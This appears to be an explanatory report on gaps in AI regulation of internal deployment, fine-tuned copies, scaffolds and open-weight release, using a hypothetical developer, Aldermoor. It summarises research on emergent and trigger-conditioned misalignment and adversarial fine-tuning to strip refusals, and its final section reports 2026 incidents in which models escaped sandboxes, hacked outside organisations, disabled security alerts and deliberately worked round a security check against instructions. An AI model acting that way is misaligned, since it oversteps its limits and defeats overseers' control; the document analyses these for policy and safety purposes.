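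The EU AI Act distinguishes an AI model from an AI system, which combines a model with other software. A company's duties for a general-purpose model begin when it places the model on the market. For a system, they can also begin when the company puts it into service, which includes supplying it for the company's "own use".

If Aldermoor only stores Alder's weights on a server, it has not obviously placed a model on the market. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* describes how the Act could nevertheless reach Alder before any customer does:

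1. Aldermoor's engineers connect Alder to a code editor and the company's servers, which makes it part of an AI system.
2. They start using the system for their work in the EU, so Aldermoor has put it into service for its own use.
3. Recital 97, one of the introductory passages that help readers interpret the Act, says that a model in such a system should count as placed on the market. Aldermoor now has a provider's duties for Alder.

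This reading would cover most of the internal models that companies rely on, because a model usually needs tools and infrastructure to do practical work. But important parts of the boundary remain untested, and a company could dispute the last step. The argument also concerns internal use in the EU, so it may not apply to a company whose engineers all work in California.

The Act exempts systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Aldermoor could rely on this exemption for a model it trained to deceive people so that researchers could study deception. The exemption probably would not cover Alder's work writing training code for Alder 1.1, because that is commercial product development. A separate exclusion covers research and testing before a model reaches the market or a system enters service, but it should not apply once a system is in use.

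The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out how companies that sign it can comply with the Act. Under its safety and security chapter, they should assess severe risks throughout a model's life, including before release. Signatories define their own risk tiers and decide how much risk is acceptable, so they could classify internal use as low-risk and apply weaker safeguards. The Code does not let them choose which models the Act covers.

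The Code requires a detailed Model Report, with test results and descriptions of capabilities, when a company places a model on the market. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* predicts that, for a model used only inside the company, regulators will mainly see the company's high-level framework and any serious incident reports. This seems inconsistent with the paper's reading of Recital 97. If building Alder into an internal tool counts as placing it on the market, Aldermoor should presumably have to write a Model Report for it. Until a regulator or court settles the question, two careful companies could disagree about whether the same internal model needs a report.

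After the first report, changes trigger updates under the Code. OpenAI says it will update a report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something, such as further training or a new use inside OpenAI's own systems, has materially undermined the case for accepting the risks. It will also consider an update every six months for its most capable models. It will deem the six-month update unnecessary if capabilities have not materially changed since the last update, if the model is similarly safe or safer, or if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.

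The last exception saves work on a report that will soon be out of date. But customers may keep using Alder 1.0 for a year after Alder 1.1 is released, so someone should still check whether the old report describes the version they are using.

### How much a customer can change

The European Commission's 2025 guidelines are usually read to mean that a firm that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than one third of the computation used to train the original.

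Assume that this is the rule and that Aldermoor used 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train Alder. The threshold is then:

(3 × 10²⁵) ÷ 3 = 10²⁵ operations

A hospital software firm fine-tunes Alder on its own records, using 10²¹ operations. It falls short of the threshold by a factor of:

10²⁵ ÷ 10²¹ = 10,000

Even if the Commission added repeated training runs together, the firm would have to do the same run more than 10,000 times before it became a provider of the modified model.

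That result is sensible for this firm, which has trained Alder to write discharge letters and has neither the staff nor the money to produce a frontier risk assessment. Computation is also fairly easy to measure. A rule based on danger would fit the purpose better, but the firm would need expensive tests to find out whether it was covered.

A criminal could spend the same 10²¹ operations training Alder to write attack programs. Fine-tuning can change what a model will do with a tiny fraction of the computation used to train it originally, and a threshold based on computation would apply equally to both customers. Classifying small modifiers as providers would not solve the problem, because the criminal would be unlikely to file a risk assessment. The more useful duty falls on Aldermoor, as the seller of fine-tuning. If its assessment covers only the original model, the modified copies may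 not be assessed by anyone with a provider's duties.

California's law requires a large developer to explain how it decides that a model is "substantially modified enough to require disclosures", but it sets no fixed amount of computation at which changes to the developer's own models meet that standard. Aldermoor could choose a test that catches small but dangerous changes, or one that almost never requires a new disclosure.

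### Internal use in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. New York's RAISE Act followed in December and takes effect in January 2027. Both define deployment as making a frontier model available to a third party. Aldermoor can therefore let every engineer use Alder without deploying it under either law, and it does not have to publish a transparency report until it offers the model to a third party.

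Both laws add separate duties for internal use, however. A large frontier developer must:

- explain in its published framework how it assesses catastrophic risk from internal use;
- review its assessments when it decides whether to use a model "extensively internally";
- send regulators a confidential summary of its internal-use assessments every quarter;
- state in an incident report whether internal use was involved.

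Neither law defines "extensively". Twelve of Aldermoor's engineers might try Alder in January, 80 use it in February and all 600 depend on it by April. The company could reasonably hold its review at any of these stages, or argue that even 600 people are only testing a product. Counting users wouldn't be enough to decide when a review is needed, because one agent with permission to change the company's servers might pose more risk than hundreds of people asking questions.

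The two laws are nearly identical in how they treat internal use, but *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* identifies several differences in how regulators would learn about a problem:

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Developers must register | No | Yes, and renew every two years |
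| Protection for safety staff who raise concerns | Yes | Not in the Act |
| Geographic limit | None listed | Models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York |

Officials will learn from New York's register which companies to watch, but not which models those companies use internally. In California, an employee has more legal protection if she reports an omission from her employer's quarterly summary. Officials might learn more about a developer that operates in both states than they would under either law alone.

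### Three gaps in the rules

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* sorts these weaknesses into three categories. It analyzes legal texts as they stood in January 2026, so it shows what a company might be able to leave out, but not how many companies do.

The paper's clearest example of limited scope is a proposed US federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would require developers of very large models to take part in a government evaluation programme and hand over code, training data and weights on request. The main penalty for not complying is a ban on deploying the model, and the bill defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody. A company could therefore ignore the programme and use its model to automate its own research for years without doing anything the ban covers.

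Another gap is that product rules usually assume a company finishes a version, has it assessed and then sells it. But internal systems can change every day, and one assessed model can become several variants for different teams. Both the EU and the state laws let the company decide when a change is large enough to matter.

Suppose Aldermoor trains its internal copy of Alder every night, and each night the model's score on a hacking test rises by 0.5%. Company policy requires a new assessment after a 5% improvement. After 60 nights the score has risen by about 35%, because 1.005⁶⁰ is roughly 1.35. The policy never requires an assessment if it compares each version with the previous night's, but it requires one after the tenth night if it compares each version with the last one Aldermoor assessed. OpenAI's six-month check uses the second kind of comparison, because it covers all changes since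 the last update. A law could require the same baseline without specifying how large a change triggers a new assessment.

The third gap is that regulators may not know what to ask about. When a company releases a model, customers complain about it, researchers test it and journalists write about it, but nobody outside the company sees a model that only employees use. The federal bill would let officials demand extensive information, but they would first have to learn that the model existed. California and New York require quarterly summaries but not the underlying test data, and neither law provides an independent way to check the summaries. US nuclear regulators, by contrast, have inspectors at plants who can access monitoring data.

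This last gap makes the other two harder to correct, because outside reviewers cannot object that a safety case omits internal use they do not know about.

### Why the rules stop where they do

Some of these limits protect useful research. A researcher might train 50 experimental variants of Alder in a week, most of which aren't useful and are taken no further. If each needed its own safety case, Aldermoor would do much less research, including safety research. No definition will cleanly separate research from use when a model is both an experiment and a working tool, such as a trial version that engineers use to fix real code while recording its mistakes.

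Companies also have trade secrets to protect, since test results can reveal how they build their models. A regulator that holds copies of these documents becomes a target for thieves. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* points to other high-risk industries where officials check confidential information without publishing it. Doing this for AI would require spending money on secure facilities and expert staff, but there are plenty of precedents for both.

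The paper compares two better ways to decide which systems developers must assess. One is to consider whether the company relies on a system's work, whether the system can reach sensitive infrastructure, and whether it runs with reduced safeguards. These criteria fit the risk well, but regulators would have to trust the company's description of the system. The other is to set a fixed threshold, such as the total computation a company uses to run a model internally. Regulators could verify that more easily, but it would cover some harmless models that run constantly and miss some dangerous ones that run rarely.

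A rule could use both. Aldermoor might have to assess Alder when the model gains permission to change live code or when its internal use passes a fixed amount of computation, whichever comes first. The computation limit would catch heavy use that Aldermoor had described as an experiment, but not a small, dangerous deployment that the company failed to report. Employees would still need a safe way to report such a deployment.

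General laws can also apply to activity that a definition of deployment excludes. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a July incident in which models under test escaped their environment and hacked into Hugging Face. The suit alleges that OpenAI's inadequate security and monitoring during testing created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported that Bonta's office called the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI company has identified.

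Bonta still has to prove his allegations, but the suit gives developers a reason to assess their testing as carefully as their products, because a company can be sued over a model it has never released. The suit does not set out in advance what that assessment should contain.

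## Experiments on models that are fine-tuned or given new tools

Rules that measure a modification by the computation it uses rely on the assumption that a little extra training changes a model only slightly. Researchers can check this by testing a model before and after altering it or the software around it. If a small alteration has a large effect, a safety case based on tests of the original model provides little evidence about the altered one.

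### Training data with unintended effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples in which an assistant answers coding requests with insecure code without mentioning the flaws. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began giving disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code, such as saying that it wanted to take over the world. Copies trained on secure code did not do this. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment.

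How often emergent misalignment appears depends on the questions asked. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the original figure of 20% misaligned answers came from eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected after seeing the answers, because they were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the figure was 6%. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also describe the effect in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* as broad but uneven across questions, so a short test can easily overstate or miss it.

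Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then had both copies complete 240 unfinished sentences. One sentence was about what the speaker would do to someone who had betrayed their trust. A DeepSeek model trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code described hunting the person down with a gun. Another AI model scored the completions, and its scores agreed only moderately with those of a second AI judge.

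The effect appeared again in GPT-4o. Of the 12 open-weight models, two showed it in both training runs and three in only one. The two that showed it in both were the only instruction-trained models with more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), which also used twins trained on secure code for comparison, reports a fall in alignment in all four models it tested, including two Qwen models above that size. Tests on a small model are therefore poor evidence that a large one is immune.

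Suppose Birchline, the firm that sells a coding agent to banks, fine-tunes Alder on the banks' past code changes so that it learns their style. Nobody at Birchline means any harm, but some of the old code contains unnoticed security flaws. Aldermoor's check for malicious training data might let the data through, because each example looks like ordinary work. The original experiment overstates this danger in one respect, because every example in it was insecure, while only some of the banks' code is.

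### Altered copies that pass the standard tests

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and a later OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. They then asked the original eight questions both plainly and with an instruction to format the answer as Python code, as in the training examples.

| Model | Insecure share of training data | Misaligned answers, plain questions | Misaligned answers, laid out as code |
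|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

The trigger can also be a topic unrelated to code, such as fish. In another experiment, GPT-4o was fine-tuned on recipes, of which 20% were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The fine-tuned model gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

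Dubiński and colleagues also trained models on insecure code, then tried to repair them by fine-tuning them on up to 10,000 harmless conversations. The resulting models could pass the standard tests but still misbehave when a prompt looked like code.

This is awkward for Aldermoor if it plans to retest each customer's copy of Alder before switching it on. Birchline's copy might pass every standard question, but Birchline's agent works on code all day, so the cue missing from the test is present in almost every task. Aldermoor should add test prompts that resemble the customer's own training data. It can do this for its hosted service, where it can read the data, but not for copies of Alder Mini that people train on their own computers.

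Dubiński and colleagues describe their experiments as small-scale and artificial. The tests also score written answers, and a model that writes something alarming about world domination will not necessarily sabotage a bank's software.

Schreiber and Goldstein think developers can avoid emergent misalignment by stopping training earlier. Their models learned most of the coding task before the misalignment appeared. In five of the seven cases where it appeared, stopping beforehand would have kept at least 90% of the improvement on the task. However, the last safe step varied from 8 to 36 out of about 40, and they found it by comparing each model with a matching model trained on secure code, which a customer would not normally train. Under adversarial prompts, one of their early-stopped models also behaved much like the fully trained one, so stopping early may sometimes hide the problem.

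The researchers could not inspect the intermediate stages for GPT-4o, but lowering the learning rate (how far each training step changes the model) removed about three-quarters of the misalignment with little loss of performance. Aldermoor could impose a similar limit on everyone who uses its fine-tuning service, but not on people who have downloaded the weights.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

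Some customers will alter a model to cause harm. Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss model in August 2025, its researchers tried to build the most dangerous version they could. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) explain in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that developers of earlier open-weight models had usually reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Those refusal rates don't cover altered versions, and an attacker has no reason to leave the model as released.

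They assumed a skilled attacker with good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could not build a comparable model from nothing. Playing this attacker, they worked in four stages:

1. They rewarded the larger gpt-oss model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities.
2. They trained a version on specialist biology tasks while it used a web browser.
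3. They trained another version on 264 capture-the-flag hacking exercises, with a command line and a browser.
4. They compared the results with three other open-weight models and with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its High threshold in both fields.

On one biology test, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After the attack, it scored above the roughly 20% that the researchers estimated for human experts. A developer who had used the zero in an inability argument would have been wrong about what the model could do.

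On other tests, the altered model did worse. It was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, and it beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's internal biology tests, by a single point. On outside tests from the non-profit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3.

The hacking version barely improved, and it completed none of the five simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional-level exercises. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching downloaded code for flaws, but would risk being noticed on a live network.

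OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered versions did not reach High capability in either field, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The researchers also thought the release would add little to what people could already do with other open-weight models. They had not attacked those other models in the same way, so the comparison probably overstated gpt-oss's relative danger.

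This study widens the system boundary, so its conclusion covers both gpt-oss and the copies that a well-funded attacker could plausibly make from it. Adversarial fine-tuning tests before release seem to be rare. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that they knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported them.

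OpenAI was testing its own product, though, and its failure to make a model dangerous does not prove that nobody else can. Wallace and colleagues say their training data was limited and their scaffolds were simple. Many of the hacking failures were general, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach. Better scaffolds might fix some of these without further training.

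### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer can also try to make a model harder to alter for harmful purposes. Companies usually add safeguards after a model has learned the dangerous material, and further training can undo them. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether a model is harder to alter if it never learns the material.

Researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained one on unfiltered text. For the others, they removed documents that seemed related to biological threats, and the strictest filter removed 8 to 9% of the documents. The filtered models performed about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects but had much less knowledge of biological threats.

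O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the material that had been removed from their training data. After 10,000 training steps on 305 million tokens (pieces of text) about the subject, the models still showed substantial resistance to learning it. Safeguards added after training had failed with less than a tenth as much fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia text was enough to break some of those safeguards, but it did not affect the filtered models.

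When O'Brien and colleagues put a relevant scientific abstract in the prompt, the filtered models could use it to answer questions. This matters for the system boundary because a model with a search tool can therefore obtain some of the knowledge that its developer left out. The researchers also added circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of a chosen subject. Filtering and circuit breaking together resisted fine-tuning and supplied abstracts when each was used alone, but failed when an attacker used both.

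Aldermoor could make a similar mistake by testing fine-tuned copies of Alder without tools and the original with tools, but never fine-tuned copies with tools. Both tests could come out well, and a customer who fine-tuned Alder and connected it to a search engine would still have a system that nobody had assessed.

*Deep Ignorance* used small models and tested them mostly with multiple-choice questions about facts. Answering these is far easier than making a weapon. Its attacker was also much weaker than OpenAI's. Each fine-tuning attack took about 17 hours on two processors, which would cost about $100 at an assumed price of $3 per processor-hour. A budget of $1 million would buy nearly 10,000 times as much computing. The experiment shows that filtering raises the cost of an attack, but not that it would stop a well-funded team.

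OpenAI roughly halved some biology-related datasets when it trained gpt-oss, but Wallace and colleagues found no clear effect on the model's performance in biology. A milder filter may therefore achieve very little. Whether filtering can work for hacking is an open question, according to Casper and colleagues, because people need much of the same knowledge to defend a network. Filtering is therefore a doubtful remedy for Alder, whose hacking ability is closely related to the coding skill that customers pay for.

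### Gains from the surrounding software

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, but a scaffold can change what the system achieves without altering them. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed early evidence on improvements from tools, prompting methods, scaffolds and ways of choosing the best of several answers. It also covered some cheap fine-tuning, such as training a model to use a browser.

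Because these methods help with different tasks, the review converted each gain into a common unit, the extra training computation that would have produced the same improvement. Most methods were worth more than a fivefold increase in computation, and some more than twentyfold. Aldermoor used 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train Alder. A fivefold gain would make Alder perform on that task like a model trained with:

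5 × (3 × 10²⁵) = 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations

Methods that involved fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, so a customer could make this gain while staying far below the threshold at which EU guidelines treat someone who modifies a model as a provider. Davidson and colleagues did no experiments of their own, and their figures describe the models and benchmarks of 2023. The gains from different methods also do not simply multiply, because two methods that fix the same weakness may together add little more than one alone.

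A more recent comparison uses ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games from the organisation ARC Prize. The games come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with ARC Prize's official scaffold and 38.3% with OpenAI's.

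OpenAI had changed two settings. The official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. When the record grew too long, the scaffold deleted the oldest part. OpenAI's version kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it. The company has an interest in higher scores, but it uses the same settings in its own products, so the higher figure is more relevant to what its customers get.

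### One model with two scores

ARC Prize later tested GPT-6 Astra with both kinds of scaffold, which it calls harnesses. In its Standard harness, a model carries forward only the visible notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores on the benchmark's semi-private games for several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

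| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The headline scores, 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the adapter, are the best from each column. They come from different effort settings, but the gap is large in every row. As TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes, Astra scored 34 points more with no reasoning effort in the adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. The best adapter run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 against $26,000, so a tight budget would not have ruled out the higher score.

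Suppose a developer had argued that a model is safe if it scores below 70% on some test of a dangerous skill, and that the scores on this test came out like Astra's. The argument would succeed with one scaffold and fail with the other, although the weights are the same. Write C(*m*, *s*) for the score of model *m* with scaffold *s*, and T for the limit. Testing with a single scaffold *s*₀ establishes only that:

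C(*m*, *s*₀) < T

An inability argument holds only if C(*m*, *s*) stays below T for every plausible scaffold and altered copy. One counterexample refutes the argument, and the person who finds it may not work for the developer.

Strands Agents, which offers an open-source toolkit for building AI agents, claims that Anthropic's model Opus 5 scored 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 using the toolkit, compared with 30.16% on the benchmark's leaderboard. Strands is reporting on its own product, and the two scores may not come from the same set of games. If the claim is roughly right, a firm other than the model's developer more than tripled its score.

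The model may also build part of the scaffold. When ARC Prize gave Astra a third harness in which it could run code, Astra wrote map readers, route planners and small software libraries for individual games. A developer who assesses a model with a fixed list of tools would also have to consider the tools that the model can make with them.

ARC Prize has a good reason to keep its Standard harness. Researchers comparing models from different companies need to test them all under the same conditions, and a simple scaffold makes each model's own weaknesses easier to see. TNW describes how press coverage, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% in the adapter with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% in the Standard harness, and so credited the model with an improvement that came partly from the scaffold. A safety assessor is not ranking models, and should care more about the best result a user could get.

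### Why the puzzles do not measure danger

Astra's score of 99.9% on the games does not show whether it is dangerous, and a score of 62.7% would not have either. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize says they do not represent the complexity of the real world. A hacker has to deal with defenders who react, incomplete information and the risk of discovery, so finding out whether Astra can break into a network requires testing it on networks.

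Aldermoor also cannot assume a gain of the same size. The Provider Adapter raised Astra's best puzzle score by 37 points, but none of the extra methods that Wallace and colleagues tried on gpt-oss for hacking, including additional scaffolding, added more than four points. The difference could come from the models, the tasks or the quality of the scaffolds. Memory probably matters more in a long game than in a short exercise. A real intrusion may also take many steps, which is a reason to run the test on intrusions.

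The puzzle results show that an ordinary choice about memory can make a capable model score far below its ability. They also cast doubt on old negative results. For example, OpenAI tested gpt-oss with simple scaffolds in 2025, but anyone who downloaded it can now run it in a 2026 scaffold.

### Margins, worst-case tests and restricted access

Aldermoor has three remedies, and they suit its products differently.

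| Remedy | Alder through the API | Alder on the fine-tuning service | Alder Mini's downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave a safety margin | Retest as scaffolds improve | Retest as training methods improve | The margin must last as long as the copies do |
| Test the strongest plausible alteration | Try the best available scaffolds | Also fine-tune, under the limits that customers face | Also fine-tune, with no limits |
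| Restrict access | Filter requests and close accounts | Also check the data and cap the training | Not possible after release |

A margin is the easiest of these to apply, but its size is hard to choose. Suppose Aldermoor sets a limit of 50% on a hacking test and Alder scores 20% with a plain scaffold, leaving a margin of 30 points. If a new scaffold raised Alder's score by the same factor that separated GPT-5.6 Sol's scores under OpenAI's two settings, Alder would reach about 58%, above the limit. If the gain were four points, as with gpt-oss, most of the margin would be unnecessary, and Aldermoor might have held back a useful product without good reason. A time limit on the margin helps only if Aldermoor can withdraw the model when it expires.

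*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends a larger margin for models whose weights anyone can download. A capability should count as dangerous at a lower level in these models than in others, because more people can alter them and nobody supervises their use. Developers would use their judgement to set that level, considering how well society could withstand the harm.

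Testing the strongest plausible alteration replaces part of that judgement with a measurement. Suppose Alder Mini scores 5% on the hacking test as released, because it refuses most of the tasks. Aldermoor's specialists train it to stop refusing, and the score rises to 28%. They then train it on hacking exercises, which raises the score to 36%. With the best scaffold they can build, the altered model scores 47%, only three points below Aldermoor's limit of 50%. Aldermoor now has an argument about altered copies, which it didn't have when it had tested only the released version.

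The specialists have to decide whom to imitate. Tse and colleagues distinguish between ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and attackers with resources like an AI developer's. A professional team can remove the safeguards once and publish the result for everyone else to download, so the weaker groups don't need to do the difficult work themselves. Aldermoor should therefore imitate the strongest group that might plausibly share its work, even if most users of Alder Mini could never alter the model.

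No list of the ways to alter a model is complete. Most experiments concern fine-tuning, but people can also merge two models, delete parts of one or edit its internal processing. Casper and colleagues report that researchers have not thoroughly studied these methods against models designed to resist tampering. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model requires malicious fine-tuning, but finds it unclear how to estimate the worst case rigorously. Developers should therefore report the estimate they get from such fine-tuning as a lower limit on what attackers can achieve.

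The test also creates a hazard, because Aldermoor's specialists now have a copy of Alder Mini that never refuses and has been trained in hacking. OpenAI kept the weights of its altered models private. Aldermoor must secure its copy too, and should include it in the safety case for internal use.

Restricting access works even when nobody knows how dangerous an altered model would be. Aldermoor can close an account, reject training data or switch off a tool. However, a customer's scaffold usually runs on the customer's computers, so Aldermoor sees the requests that reach Alder but not everything the scaffold does with the replies. Detecting harmful training data that an attacker has disguised is also an open problem, according to Casper and colleagues.

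*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues against restricting open-weight models. It cites an experiment in which researchers compromised a closed OpenAI model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, through the company's own fine-tuning service, using ten examples and less than $0.20. Keeping the weights private does not protect a model if outsiders can fine-tune it. This is a sound objection to a safety case that assumes closed models cannot be altered. Open-weight and closed models still differ, however, because OpenAI could improve its checks or close the service after learning of the attack.

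### Why release is permanent

Once Aldermoor publishes Alder Mini's weights, people can run the model without the API's filter, accounts and logs. The model at first still refuses what it was trained to refuse, but Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight text models have already been fine-tuned to disable their safeguards.

Aldermoor cannot take the model back either. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then learned that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so it returned everyone to an earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss, which had more than three million downloads a month. OpenAI could ask websites to stop offering it, but existing copies would still work and their owners could pass them on. A corrected version would help only the people who chose to install it.

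An error in the safety case therefore has different consequences for the two products. If someone later discovers that a new scaffold makes Alder dangerous, Aldermoor can suspend the API while it investigates, but for Alder Mini it can only warn people. The inability argument for Alder Mini therefore has to hold against scaffolds and training methods that do not exist yet, for as long as anyone keeps a copy.

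The release may also weaken the safety case for the API product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that attackers may use open-weight models to find vulnerabilities in similar closed ones. If Alder Mini resembles Alder, an attacker could privately test jailbreaks on it until one works, then try that one on Alder. Separate safety cases for the two products could miss this risk.

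These reasons for care before release have to be weighed against the benefits. Tse and colleagues point out that defenders can run an open-weight model on their own computers, hospitals can keep sensitive data on their premises, and independent researchers can check a developer's claims. Outsiders could repeat Aldermoor's worst-case test on Alder Mini and publish a better attack, which they could not do as thoroughly with a closed model. If they succeed, the public learns that Aldermoor's argument was wrong, but only after the weights have been released.

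A developer can get some of that scrutiny earlier by releasing the model in stages. In August 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai announced that it would delay releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that selected security partners would get access while Z.ai tested and strengthened its controls. Tse and colleagues, who include Z.ai staff, say the company then widened access and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

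Under their framework, a developer should release weights without restrictions only if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable for both the original model and likely modified versions, including maliciously fine-tuned ones. If the risk is higher but tolerable, the developer can give access to vetted researchers or offer the model through an API while continuing the assessment. If the model crosses one of the framework's red lines, the developer suspends the release.

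Aldermoor could use the same approach by offering Alder Mini on its fine-tuning service for several months before publishing the weights. It would see what customers try to build and could still withdraw the model if a fine-tuned copy turned out to be dangerous. However, the attackers it most needs to observe might avoid the service if they know the release date, because they can wait and download the weights.

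## Incidents during internal use, training and testing

A developer that delays a release still uses the model internally. For months before anyone can download Alder Mini, Aldermoor's researchers train it, its testers try to make it misbehave, and its engineers use it in their work. A safety case that begins at release does not cover those months. In 2026, models from several companies got into other organisations' computers during the developers' own tests.

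### The warning from 2025

In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) warned that the most advanced AI systems would first be used inside the companies that built them, and that nobody appeared to be governing this use. All but one of the authors worked at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for safety risks.

Internal deployment here means that a system is available only to the organisation that developed it. Employees and other AI systems may have privileged access to it, and the organisation can use it for especially valuable work, above all its own AI research.

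Stix and colleagues expected commercial pressure to increase internal use. A company that automates its researchers' work gets further ahead of its rivals, and it may then keep its best model from customers to protect that lead. Some models might never be released, so nobody would write the safety case that normally comes before a product launch.

Their main fear was that a scheming model used in the research process could gain access and resources without anyone noticing. They also feared that a company could quietly accumulate enough power to disrupt democratic institutions. They recommended testing for scheming before internal use begins, limiting who may use a model and under what conditions, and setting up an internal board to oversee these decisions. They also recommended giving selected government agencies information about the models and involving them in emergency planning.

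Stix and colleagues acknowledged that little public evidence about internal use existed at the time, so they drew on incentives, legal texts and the experience of other dangerous industries. The incidents of 2026 support their concern about what happens inside companies. But most published accounts describe agents that went too far in pursuing an assigned task, rather than agents with a secret aim of their own.

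Their definition also leaves unclear whether a model being tested counts as internally deployed. A company could say it does not, either because the model is not yet available for use or because an outside evaluator has access to it, so it is not available only to its developer.

### Five incidents

| Incident | Stage | Interface that failed | Who controlled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A long-running OpenAI model publishes a result without permission | An evaluation, during a period of limited internal use | Test environment and internet | OpenAI |
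| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | Evaluation | Test environment and internet; also agents that should have worked alone | OpenAI |
| Anthropic and Meta models reach real organisations | Evaluation | Test network and real networks | The developer and, reportedly, an outside testing firm |
| An OpenAI model reaches the internet on September 20 | Reinforcement learning | Training network and internet | OpenAI |
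| An OpenAI agent switches off security alerts | Internal deployment | User's instructions and monitoring system | OpenAI |

None of the published safety cases compared earlier covers these models. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework did not cover them in July either, because it requires safeguards during development only for models declared Critical, and OpenAI had not yet declared any.

### A model that kept trying

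In July 2026, OpenAI described what went wrong during limited, monitored use by staff of a general-purpose model it had trained to work on its own for very long periods. One task was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and the model found a useful improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging service, but the contest's instructions ask entrants to submit through GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model followed the contest's instructions, spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox (the closed environment in which it ran) and published the result.

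Earlier models had stopped when they met the same barriers. The sandbox had therefore looked secure partly because no model had tried for long to get past them. A test with the previous model would have given an accurate result, but that result would have stopped being useful as soon as OpenAI put a more persistent model in the same sandbox.

OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it. Six later record entries cite it, including one from Anthropic's model Opus 4.7, which another firm, Prime Intellect, was evaluating on the same contest. The unreleased model's work had thus reached a competitor's model. This did no obvious harm, because the result was only a better way to train a small model. If Alder published a working attack program, others could copy it before Aldermoor deleted the page, even if Aldermoor acted as quickly as OpenAI did.

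OpenAI also found that approving or blocking actions one at a time was not enough, because the model could get a forbidden result through a series of steps that each looked acceptable. In one case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem and deliberately worked round a security check that had stopped it. OpenAI's new monitor covers the whole session and can pause it.

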